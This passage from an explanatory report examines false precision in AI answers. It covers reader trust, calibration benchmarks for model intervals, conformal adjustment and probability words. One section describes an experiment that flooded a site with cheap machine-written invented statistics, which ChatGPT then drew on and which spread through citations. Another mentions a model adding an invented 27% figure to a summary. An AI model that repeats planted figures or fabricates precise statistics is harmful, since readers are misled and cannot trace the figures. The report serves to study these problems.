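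The harm to memory was clearer. At the end of the survey, participants tried to recall their figure, and Witteman and colleagues counted anything from about 1% to 3% as approximately right. The odds of an approximately right answer were 30% to 39% lower for people who had seen decimals. This matters for health advice because readers have to remember the figure when they make a decision. The decimals on real sites may also mean very little. Witteman and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old woman who could get a ten-year breast cancer risk of 2.1% from one calculator and 5.05399% from another.

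One explanation for the lower belief is the congruence principle, which the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten proposed. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) describes the principle as follows: an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows, and a speaker who gives a single figure for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible. On this view, precision suggests expertise only when someone could plausibly know the exact figure, as with a journey of 20.85 miles but not a stranger's 2.133% lifetime risk of kidney cancer.

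### What separates the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Task | Who gives the number | Could anyone know it that exactly? | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography answers | A person | Yes | The person's confidence | More digits seemed more confident |
| Price game | A person | Yes | Whose advice to use | Unround prices preferred |
| Kidney cancer risk | A website | No | Whether the number was believable | Whole number slightly preferred |

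Part of the conflict may be only apparent, because a reader can think a speaker is confident without believing the figure. That can't explain the price game, where people acted on the unround prices. Players in the game could compare advisers, while users of the calculator judged one number alone. This might also explain the conflict, but comparison alone doesn't make people favour more digits. When Witteman and colleagues also showed their participants a second estimate with a different number of decimals and asked them to compare the two, large majorities rated them equal on every measure.

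The two remaining explanations are that readers judge a precise number by whether the quantity can be known that precisely, or by who gives the number. These experiments can't separate the two. If readers go by what can be known, they will trust a chatbot's decimals about train fares and distrust its decimals about their own future health. If they go by the source, they may discount a chatbot's decimals as they would a calculator's, since people know a machine can print any number of digits. But a chatbot also writes in sentences, as a person does, so readers might instead treat its digits as they would a person's. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same figure to different numbers of decimal places, attributed to a person, a calculator or a chatbot, for quantities that can and can't be known exactly.

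Even if the congruence principle is right, it offers limited protection against invented figures, because it depends on the reader noticing that the precision is unwarranted. "Your risk is 2.133%" may raise suspicion, but Claude also added a claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% to its summary of Illingworth's paper. Researchers could have measured such an effect, so a reader would need to know that they hadn't in order to recognize the precision as unwarranted.

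It is also uncertain whether the number of digits changes what people do. In *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, Krull, Boecker and Loschelder (2021) tested whether exact figures persuade more because they suggest competence, or round ones because people process them more easily. They put signs by the lifts in two buildings on a German campus saying that seven minutes of stair climbing helps to reduce the risk of a heart attack, by 60% in one building and by 61.87% in the other. A third building had no sign. Neither sign had a detectable effect on lift use over 36 days and 23,766 rides. A second study in other buildings also found no detectable effect on the share of people who took the stairs.

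These results don't show that digits are unimportant. In the second study about 90% of people already took the stairs, which left little room for any sign to work. (The signs were themselves an example of false precision. Krull and colleagues based them on a finding about *men*, whose risk of *coronary death* was 62% lower if they did an equivalent amount of vigorous exercise.)

Learning whether a forecast was right affects the forecaster's credibility much more than the forecast's wording does. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) gave 258 people a story about a financial adviser who estimated the chance that a share price would rise substantially. After learning what happened, participants rated the adviser's credibility at 6.97 on average if the forecast was accurate and 3.92 if it was inaccurate.

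Numbers had no general advantage over words in that experiment. When the price rose against expectations, an adviser who had said "about a 20% chance" kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". When it fell as expected, the adviser who had said "unlikely" kept more. Using a number or a word made no difference when the adviser had forecast a likely rise. Collins and Mandel think people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy, so they blame or credit the adviser once they know the result. People who read a statistic in a chatbot's answer rarely find out whether it was right, and may repeat a wrong figure for years.

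### Trust in chatbots

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from before chatbots were common suggesting that people tend to see a machine's output as more objective and accurate than equivalent work by a person. In the paper's own experiment, 500 participants viewed ready-made chatbot conversations about health topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. A control group saw only a generic disclaimer, while the others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. For some participants, the cards also explained why the risks arise.

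The cards lowered trust in the models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They did not make participants more confident about when to rely on a model. Without the cards, people with a poorer understanding of language models trusted them more and were more confident about when to rely on them.

Zhou and colleagues varied the warnings and kept the conversations the same, so the experiment doesn't show how readers react to digits. But it suggests a limit to what warnings can do about false precision. A reader who trusts a chatbot less in general may doubt a correct figure and an invented one equally. To tell them apart, the reader needs information about the individual figure, such as where it came from.

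### Models as readers of numbers

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that three older models tended to take round prices as exact. The same tendency could affect the figures that models repeat from the web, which many now search before answering. If a web page gives "50%" as a rough figure and a model takes it as exact, the model may repeat it without saying that it is approximate.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked the models how likely a kettle, watch or laptop was to cost various amounts. The answers correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, so the habit doesn't come from a lack of information about prices. The models used that information poorly when they interpreted what a speaker meant. The researchers then gave them a worked example that went through the speaker's possible intentions and the usual price before reaching an interpretation. The correlation between the models' and people's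 readings rose from 0.37 to 0.60 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.53 to 0.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures cover exaggeration ("it cost $10,000" about a kettle) as well as rounding, so they don't show how much of the improvement concerned round numbers.

Wu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 30 new people and newer models as part of CogGym. The new participants' average answers accounted for 79% of the variation in the original participants' answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accounted for 39%. Gemini's 39% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62, which looks like an improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the two studies may have calculated the correlation slightly differently. It is still low for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 59% across CogGym's text experiments. So the gap extends beyond the item about the $51 laptop.

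### How an invented figure gains a source

When a model invents a statistic, a careful reader can ask for the source and find that there isn't one. This check fails if the invented figure is already on a website. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how companies appear in AI answers, set up a site with invented figures to see what search tools would do with it. He reports in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026) that within seven months the figures had reached a bank's research note, an academic article and ChatGPT's answers.

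*Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Yesilyurt filled a website with statistics written by GPT-4.1. He bought a new domain, named the site StateGlobe, and gave the model lists of countries and topics with two sentences of instructions. In a single day it wrote about 50,000 pages of statistics on subjects such as online shopping and social media in 200 countries. He later added 15,000 articles in list form. The project cost about $50, less than a tenth of a cent per page. Nobody checked the numbers, so a few may be right by luck or because GPT-4.1 had memorized them.

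Google listed almost all the pages within a week, but after two updates to its search engine they nearly disappeared from its results. ChatGPT kept opening them. Cornelißen lists the measurements that Yesilyurt reports, and each has a limit:

| Measurement | Value | Tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages ChatGPT opened while answering, over 30 days | about 72,000 | Cloudflare | Whether the answers used the figures |
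| Visits from ChatGPT since March | over 10,000 | Google Analytics | Whether visitors believed the figures |
| Domains that link to the site | over 330 | Ahrefs and Semrush | Who wrote the links, and why |

ChatGPT opened the site's 65,000 pages about 72,000 times a month, or about once per page on average. The site's reach came from its size, as no single page needed to be popular. ChatGPT sent the site about 1,400 visits a month, so if those 30 days were typical, it opened about fifty pages for every visit. This ratio is rough, because ChatGPT may open several pages for one answer and then use none of them. Most users whose answers drew on the site probably never looked at it.

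*The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 14,000 conversations from spring 2025 with models that could search the web, and found that the models often failed to credit pages they had read. If ChatGPT did the same with StateGlobe, some users received the site's figures without a link and had no way to notice that they came from an unknown website.

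The evidence for the site's influence is much weaker than the evidence for its traffic. Yesilyurt reports that the site was cited in an academic paper, in investment research from a financial group in Qatar, and in an Indian business publication. Cornelißen points out that Yesilyurt doesn't name the paper or the financial group, so outsiders can't check what they took from the site. Yesilyurt believes the writers found the site mainly through ChatGPT. That is plausible given the traffic, but they could also have found it through Google in the first weeks or through a link on another site, and someone would have to ask them to find out.

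Yesilyurt's employer also benefits from the story. He works for Peec AI, which sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers (generative engine optimisation, or GEO), and his article about the experiment ends with tips on presenting real statistics so that models will pick them up. Peec AI's own *70+ GEO statistics for 2026* (2026) uses the same format, giving a source and a date for each figure, including the claim that Google's AI summaries appear on 86.7% of searches with business intent. The traffic figures from the experiment may still be accurate, but they come from his own tools, and a dramatic result helps advertise the company. He also looked only at ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't show whether other search tools would have used the site.

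Yesilyurt calls the process citation laundering. A model repeats a figure from StateGlobe, someone copies it from the answer into a report, and other writers cite the report. In his words, "every citation made it look more trustworthy". The copies can also mislead a reader who tries to verify the number by searching for it elsewhere. Three reports that give the same figure look like three pieces of evidence, but if they all took it from one invented page, they provide no more support than that page does. A reader can check by following the links back to whoever collected the data and seeing how they did it. For a StateGlobe figure, the links would lead to a page with no survey behind it.

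Planting false information in AI answers doesn't always work this well. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on researchers who posted material on sites that AI search tools often cite. Within a week, four tools cited a concept the researchers had made up, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. This may be because only the researchers had written about the made-up concept, while a familiar topic has many other pages for a tool to choose from. The same may be true of narrow statistics. A question about email marketing in a small country may have no good answer, in which case a site with a page for every country and topic will be the only one that offers a number.

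## Stating uncertainty with intervals and words

A reader who can't trace a figure to its source can still use it sensibly if the answer shows how far off the figure may be. Models sometimes give a range without being asked for one. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, and it gave about 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million.

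A range described only as "plausible" is better than a bare number, but readers can't check it because the word doesn't specify how often such ranges should contain the true value. If a model labels its intervals 90%, nine in ten of them should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called coverage. Researchers need hundreds of questions with known answers to measure coverage, since a single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and neither result shows whether the 90% label is right.

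The interval for the doctor's 3 recoveries in 11 came from data and a formula. A model that answers from memory has no sample to put into a formula, so its interval expresses a belief, but its coverage is tested in the same way.

Models' ranges contain the truth more often when the request names a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 90% intervals instead of ranges with no stated level, the share containing the truth rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.

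### How to get an interval from a model

The simplest way to get an interval from a model is to ask for its low and high ends. Another is to ask the model the same question 100 times, drop the five lowest and five highest answers, and report the range of the rest. This takes 100 times as much compute, and it fails if the model keeps repeating the same wrong number.

Another method needs less computation because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) applied it to questions whose answer is a whole number, such as the exponent in a power of ten. For a 90% interval, the method adds up the probabilities from the largest down until the total passes 0.90. If a model gives 12 a probability of 0.50, 13 a probability of 0.30, 11 a probability of 0.15 and 14 a probability of 0.05, the total reaches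 0.95 after 12, 13 and 11, so the interval runs from 11 to 13.

This method works only if the developer's interface reveals enough of the probabilities, and many don't. It also fails if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will give C a very high probability as the next token, however uncertain the answer was before.

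### The interval score

Coverage alone is easy to game. A model could give nine intervals from zero to infinity and a tenth that is certain to be wrong, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, therefore charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and a true value $y$,

$$S = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - U,\, 0)$$

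Here $\alpha$ is the share of intervals allowed to miss the true value, which is 0.10 for 90% intervals. Each unit by which such an interval misses adds 20 to the score, and lower scores are better. If the true recovery rate is 31%, the interval "25% to 35%" scores 10, its width. The interval "29% to 30%" scores 21: 1 for its width and 20 for missing by one percentage point. The interval "0% to 100%" scores 100.

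The score is a proper scoring rule, so a model can't improve its expected score by misstating its beliefs. Raising the upper limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$ always adds $\varepsilon$ to the penalty for width, and it reduces the penalty for missing by $2\varepsilon/\alpha$ if the truth lies above the limit. This lowers the expected total penalty as long as the truth has more than an $\alpha/2$ chance of lying above the limit. The best upper limit for a 90% interval therefore has a 5% chance of being too low, and by the same reasoning the best lower limit has a 5% chance of being too high.

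In a test that mixes percentages with national budgets, the much larger budget figures would dominate the results. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms first, which makes the interval "10 to 20" as wide as "10 million to 20 million".

### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues built a benchmark, FermiEval, from a school science competition's Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know. One of its 500 test questions asks how much force a tennis player exerts on a ball served at 120 miles per hour, and the expected answer is 10³ newtons. The models gave each interval as two powers of ten, at a requested confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. The commercial models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap versions that are now old.

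On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence barely changed that rate. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the three models whose interface provided enough token probabilities.

| Requested confidence | Coverage when asked directly | Coverage from token probabilities | Score when asked directly | Score from token probabilities |
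|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Token probabilities gave much better coverage at every level, but at 90% the score got worse, presumably because the wider intervals increased the penalty more than avoiding misses reduced it. Scores at different levels aren't comparable, since the penalty for a miss by one power of ten is 20 at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level.

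Errors in the answer key may explain some of the misses. One of the paper's four sample questions asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer is roughly 4 × 10¹⁴, but the key gives 10¹³. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would have been correct but marked wrong. A few errors like this couldn't explain a shortfall of 34 percentage points, though they would keep even a perfectly calibrated model from reaching 99%. The prompt also included an instruction to keep replies under 256 tokens, which left the models little room to work out an answer.

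### Conformal adjustment

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, a developer can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee.

| Stated interval | True value | Distance outside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 26 | −4 |
| 40 to 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 10 to 16 | 15 | −1 |
| 60 to 70 | 63 | −3 |
| 5 to 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 30 to 38 | 27 | 3 |
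| 70 to 80 | 81 | 1 |
| 15 to 25 | 33 | 8 |
| 50 to 56 | 54 | −2 |

Only four of the nine intervals contain the truth. The adjustment takes four steps:

1. For each question, calculate how far the true value lies outside the interval, $s = \max(L - y,\, y - U)$. A negative number means that it lies inside.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest: −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.
3. Find the one at position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of questions and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and the eighth distance is 5.
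4. Widen every new interval by that amount at both ends. If the model next answers "30% to 40%", report "25% to 45%".

The guarantee follows from ranking the distances. If a tenth question comes from the same pool as the other nine, its distance is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the widened interval contains the truth. This holds regardless of how the model works or how bad its intervals were.

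Higher confidence levels need more questions, with a minimum of 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With nine questions and a 95% target, the rule would select the tenth-smallest of nine distances, which doesn't exist.

In FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the requested level for all three commercial models. It also improved the average interval score by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, so the better coverage outweighed the added width of the intervals.

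But the guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any single answer. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are obscure. The widened intervals might contain the truth for 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the obscure ones, which averages 90%. The 90% label would mislead someone who asks only obscure questions. If users start asking about a topic that wasn't in the pool, the guarantee no longer applies.

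In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), 80% intervals from a conventional forecasting model, not a language model, contained the actual hourly British price 77.8% of the time. A version of the adjustment that keeps updating raised this to 80.1%, but according to the paper, the adjustment could not "change which hours the interval covers". At the 90% level, where coverage was already about right, it made the intervals wider and the interval score slightly worse.

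### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain why coverage in FermiEval stayed flat when the requested confidence rose. They state this hypothesis as an assumption and then explore it mathematically. They suppose that a model has a full probability distribution over possible answers but uses only a slice of it in each reply, as if the slice were the whole distribution. The slice holds a fixed share $\beta$ of the total probability, and its position varies at random. A request for a 99% interval then produces an interval that covers 99% of the slice.

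If the full range of beliefs is accurate, coverage should be $(1-\alpha)\beta$. With $\beta = 0.65$, that is about 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, which roughly fits the hypothesis. It also roughly fits a simpler explanation, that the model gives much the same range whatever level the user requests.

Asking each question many times could distinguish the two explanations. Under the tunnel hypothesis, the limits should vary a lot between replies, and the range from the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits should be a correct 90% interval. If the model instead has a habitual width, the limits should barely vary. Epstein and colleagues prove that the first result follows from their assumption, but they report no such experiment.

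### Beliefs worth five data points

A model can also state its belief as a whole probability distribution, and a program can then calculate an interval at any level from it. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for distributions for 178 averages and shares that the researchers had calculated from three datasets: job advertisements from Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook and the US health survey NHANES. Many of these figures concerned narrow groups, such as adults with diabetes who take medication for depression, so the models were unlikely to have memorized the answers.

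The researchers compared the models' errors with those of estimates made from a few random records from each group. The models' beliefs were about as accurate as an estimate from five records. The table shows how often the central estimate of o4-mini, one of the better models tested, was closer to the truth than an estimate from records.

| Dataset | Model beat 5 records | Model beat 30 records | Model and 30 records together beat 30 records alone |
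|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37% | 9% | 71% |
| PitchBook | 51% | 51% | 82% |
| NHANES | 74% | 38% | 50% |

The PitchBook result doesn't fall with more records, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums and even 30 records give a poor estimate of the average. The last column shows that a model's guess can still be useful to someone who has a little data.

If salaries in a group have a standard deviation of $30,000, the average of five salaries has a standard error of about $13,400. That much uncertainty justifies an estimate of "about $90,000". A model that wrote $87,450 would be adding three significant digits that five records don't support.

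The models' stated uncertainty predicted their errors poorly. Even for the best models, only about 80% of the true values lay within two to three standard deviations of the central estimate, whereas a calibrated normal distribution would have 95% within two. Renda and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for percentiles, or for a mean and a spread, instead of the parameters of a distribution. Neither format made much difference, nor did changing the system prompt or the amount of reasoning. All the models in the study are now old.

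### Larger models and more reasoning

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 similar questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

This looks much worse than FermiEval's 65%, but the tasks differ. An interval from 10³ to 10⁴ spans a factor of ten, while a range for a percentage can miss the true value by a point or two.

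Larger models did better. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Raising the reasoning effort setting made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage. Some models looked more accurate at low effort only because they left more questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave no valid answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort but answered them all at high effort.

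Qin and Andriushchenko found more benefit from reasoning. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 background information about each question, the coverage of its 90% intervals rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, though GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues argue that reasoning can't make up for knowledge that a model lacks. If they are right, the two results are compatible, because reasoning can still help a model weigh evidence in the prompt.

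Web search didn't solve the problem either. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search brought the estimate closer to the truth in only 40% of comparisons. One possible reason is that the model finds a published figure for a similar group and adopts it, which would be a denominator error.

Hobor and colleagues also applied conformal adjustment, which brought coverage close to 95% for most groups of questions but made the intervals much wider. They rescaled each interval to the estimate plus or minus $q$ times the interval's original width, with $q$ typically between 2 and 5. They describe the new intervals as two to five times wider, but the formula adds $q$ full widths on each side, so they are four to ten times wider. An estimate of 25% with an interval of 20% to 30% would become 5% to 45% with $q = 2$, and would run from below zero to 75% with $q = 5$. Part of the reason is that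 each group had at most 30 questions for calibration, so few that, with a 95% target, the single worst miss sets the width for the whole group.

### Results for newer models

The main experiment in *QuantSightBench* uses 1,000 questions about quantities reported between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a fixed collection of older news articles before giving a 90% interval. All eleven models' intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

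These figures may make the models look better than they are. Two of the paper's three sample questions ask for the death toll of an air crash in June 2025 and the climate finance target that governments agreed on in 2024. Both answers were in the news before September 2025, so the test partly measures whether a model can look things up.

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Unlike the models in FermiEval, these gave noticeably wider intervals at higher confidence levels, but not wide enough, and the shortfall grew with the level. Coverage was lowest for large quantities. For most models, it was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when the answer was over 100,000.

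The most recent models still give intervals that miss the true value too often when they calculate them from data. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a table of data and the tools to analyse it, and asked them to estimate how much one variable affects another, with a 95% interval. Only 39% of the intervals contained the true effect, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score on the more realistic of the study's two exams, reached 46%.

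In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. These intervals would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. Coverage fell from 79% when the table recorded every relevant variable directly to 29% when some variables appeared only through the noisiest indirect measurements.

The models nearly always used a standard method, either a textbook formula or a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the rows. These methods measure the error that comes from having a limited number of rows. They leave out the error from reconstructing a variable from poor measurements unless the analyst includes it, and this omission probably made so many intervals too narrow. The 39% comes mostly from an exam designed to be hard, and coverage on the realistic exam was 56%.

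### Fixing the range and asking for the probability

Researchers can also fix the range and ask the model how confident it is that the true value falls within it. Michael and colleagues did this with 808 questions about life expectancy. Given a person's sex and an age they had reached, a model guessed the age at which they would die and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official US life tables.

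The five reasoning models, all from 2025, were close to calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 53.5% when the correct figure was 54.2%. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% when the correct figure was 52.8%. Across all eleven, stated confidence varied too little with the width of the range. On average, it was too high for guesses within one year (34.2%, when the correct figure was 9.6%) and too low for guesses within 20 years (80.5%, when the correct figure was 92.0%).

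This doesn't prove that fixing the range is better. Life tables are widely published, so the reasoning models may have remembered enough of them to calculate an answer, which they couldn't do for left-handed lighthouse keepers. A fair comparison would ask the same models the same questions with both methods.

Many of the models rounded their confidence to the nearest 5%, as people do, and this seems to have reduced its accuracy very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rounded 90% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 4 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely rounded and was off by 2.5 points.

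### Words in place of numbers

A word like "rare" avoids surplus digits, but the reader has to know what it means. European Commission guidelines define such words for the side effects of medicines. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) compared these definitions with how ordinary people and four chatbots interpret the words. They tested the chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in March 2025.

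| Word | European guideline | People, average | Chatbots, average | Chatbots, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% | 2% to 6% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% | 10% to 15% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% | 17% to 66% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 65% | 42% to 80% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 30% | 14% to 56% |
| Very likely | none | 84% | 82% | 77% to 90% |

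Suppose a leaflet calls headaches a "common" side effect, meaning that up to 10% of patients get them. A patient who asks a chatbot what "common" means might be told 66% by Gemini or 17% by Claude. Both figures are too high, and the patient's own guess probably would be too. A writer can prevent this misunderstanding by putting the number next to the word, as in "common (up to 1 in 10 people)".

The chatbots gave these figures only because the researchers required a number. When the researchers asked as a patient might, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no number about 93% of the time, Grok 76% and Claude 31%. The chatbots were least likely to give a number to the patients with most reason to want one. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.6, and a serious condition multiplied them by 3.3.

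People agree more on words for how likely something is. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review of 20 studies and 52 expressions, which found that different groups of people broadly agreed on most of them. The exception was "possible", on which the chatbots also disagreed. People put "very likely" at 85% on average and "unlikely" at 20%, according to figures that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines from several studies. Jackson and colleagues report similar figures of 84% and 18%.

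Choosing a word for a probability is a different task from interpreting one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on choosing words. Each model received a list of 100 probabilities, such as a flood forecasting program might produce. It described the likelihood of the event using one of seven options from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the uncertainty of the forecast using one of seven options from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". A model scored well if it used the words in a consistent order, with stronger words for higher values, and lost points for leaving words unused.

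GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood, and its choices were close to published definitions of the words. It scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no other model scored above 0.40. Most of the models were small open ones. The models did no better when they were given the list's key statistics instead of having to work them out. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

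The test itself partly explains the low uncertainty scores. All the forecasts were fairly precise. For an event with a probability of about 45%, the widest list ran from roughly 32% to 59% and the narrowest from 42% to 48%. "Completely uncertain" would describe both poorly, yet a model that never used the phrase lost points. The researchers also ranked the forecasts by a measure of how much data each was based on, which doesn't always match how spread out the numbers are. When they ranked by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

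That is still far below its score for likelihood, and the models mostly defaulted to "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". A reader who sees "somewhat certain" can't tell whether the forecast is 32% to 59% or 42% to 48%, which the model could have made clear by stating the range.

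## How numeric honesty is tested

Interval tests show whether a model can state its uncertainty when asked. Most figures in ordinary answers are given without anyone asking how uncertain they are, and they can be invented or describe the wrong group as well as be too exact. A full test would check five things about each figure.

| Question | Example of a failure | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the figure have a source? | A share of left-handed lighthouse keepers, when nobody has counted | Few. Solatorio's tags verify copied figures only |
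| Is it correct? | 3.61% for 263 out of 8,313 | Most benchmarks, including SimpleQA |
| Do the population and period match the question? | An annual risk given as a ten-year risk | LongDS-Bench and ebmNucleus, in part |
| Does the evidence support all its digits? | 27.27% after 11 patients | No common test. FermiEval and QuantSightBench score ranges on request |
| If it is an estimate, does the answer label it as one? | A bare "27%" for a guess | No common test |

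Benchmarks can't easily check the precision of an answer because their answer keys usually store a single value. A key that contains only "31%" doesn't record whether the figure came from 100 people or 100,000, so a grader can't tell whether "31.2%" is too precise. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they checked medical calculations against their implied intervals, but they didn't consider how accurate the input measurements were.

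An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. A lucky guess, for example, is correct but has no source.

### Three answers under three grading rules

Suppose the true value is 31% and three models answer "27.3%", "about 30%" and "25 to 35%". Exact-match scoring marks all three wrong, just as it would a wild guess of 80%.

A 10% tolerance accepts anything from 27.9% to 34.1%. "About 30%" passes and "27.3%" fails, since it is 12% too low. The range passes if the grader uses its midpoint and fails if both ends have to fit. (The tolerance is itself ambiguous. If it means ten percentage points, it accepts anything from 21% to 41%, and all three answers pass.)

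The interval score needs an interval for each answer. For "27.3%", take the implied interval of 27.25% to 27.35%. For "about 30%", take 25% to 35%, as if the model had rounded to the nearest ten. At 90% confidence, each percentage point by which an interval misses adds 20 to its width, so "27.3%" scores

$$0.1 + 20 \times (31 - 27.35) = 73.1$$

The other two intervals contain the truth and score 10, their width.

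| Rule | "27.3%" | "about 30%" | "25 to 35%" | Do extra digits cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not if the grader rounds the answer first |
| Within 10% of the truth | Wrong | Right | Depends on how the grader treats ranges | No |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 73.1 | 10 | 10 | Only if the digits set the assumed interval |

The tolerance rule does not penalize extra digits, because "30%", "30.4%" and "30.417%" all pass. Exact match does not penalize them either if the grader first rounds each answer to the precision of the key, since "31.4%" then becomes 31% and is marked correct. Even the interval score can miss them. If the grader assumes a margin of 10% around every answer given as a single number, "27.3%" and "27.314%" both score about 25.

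With implied intervals, most of the 73.1 is still a penalty for being wrong, since "27%" would score 71. The effect of precision is clearer in the expected score, calculated before the answer is known. If a model assigns equal probability to every value from 25% to 35%, its expected score is about 49 for "30.4%" and 10 for "25 to 35%". It could still guess "31.0%" and get an excellent 0.1, so a grader needs many questions to distinguish luck from knowledge.

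### One question about GDP

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a small trial from June 2025. Its authors asked chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK gross domestic product (GDP) in each quarter of 1973. They treated the current Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures as correct.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
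|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Google's summary above its search results | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 3.7 or 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B without web access | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

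Copilot got all four figures right on its second attempt. Perplexity and Llama gave different figures each time. Llama's figure for the first quarter ranged from −1.5 to 0.5 over four runs. Claude declined to answer. It had found the right ONS page but was looking at the annual figures.

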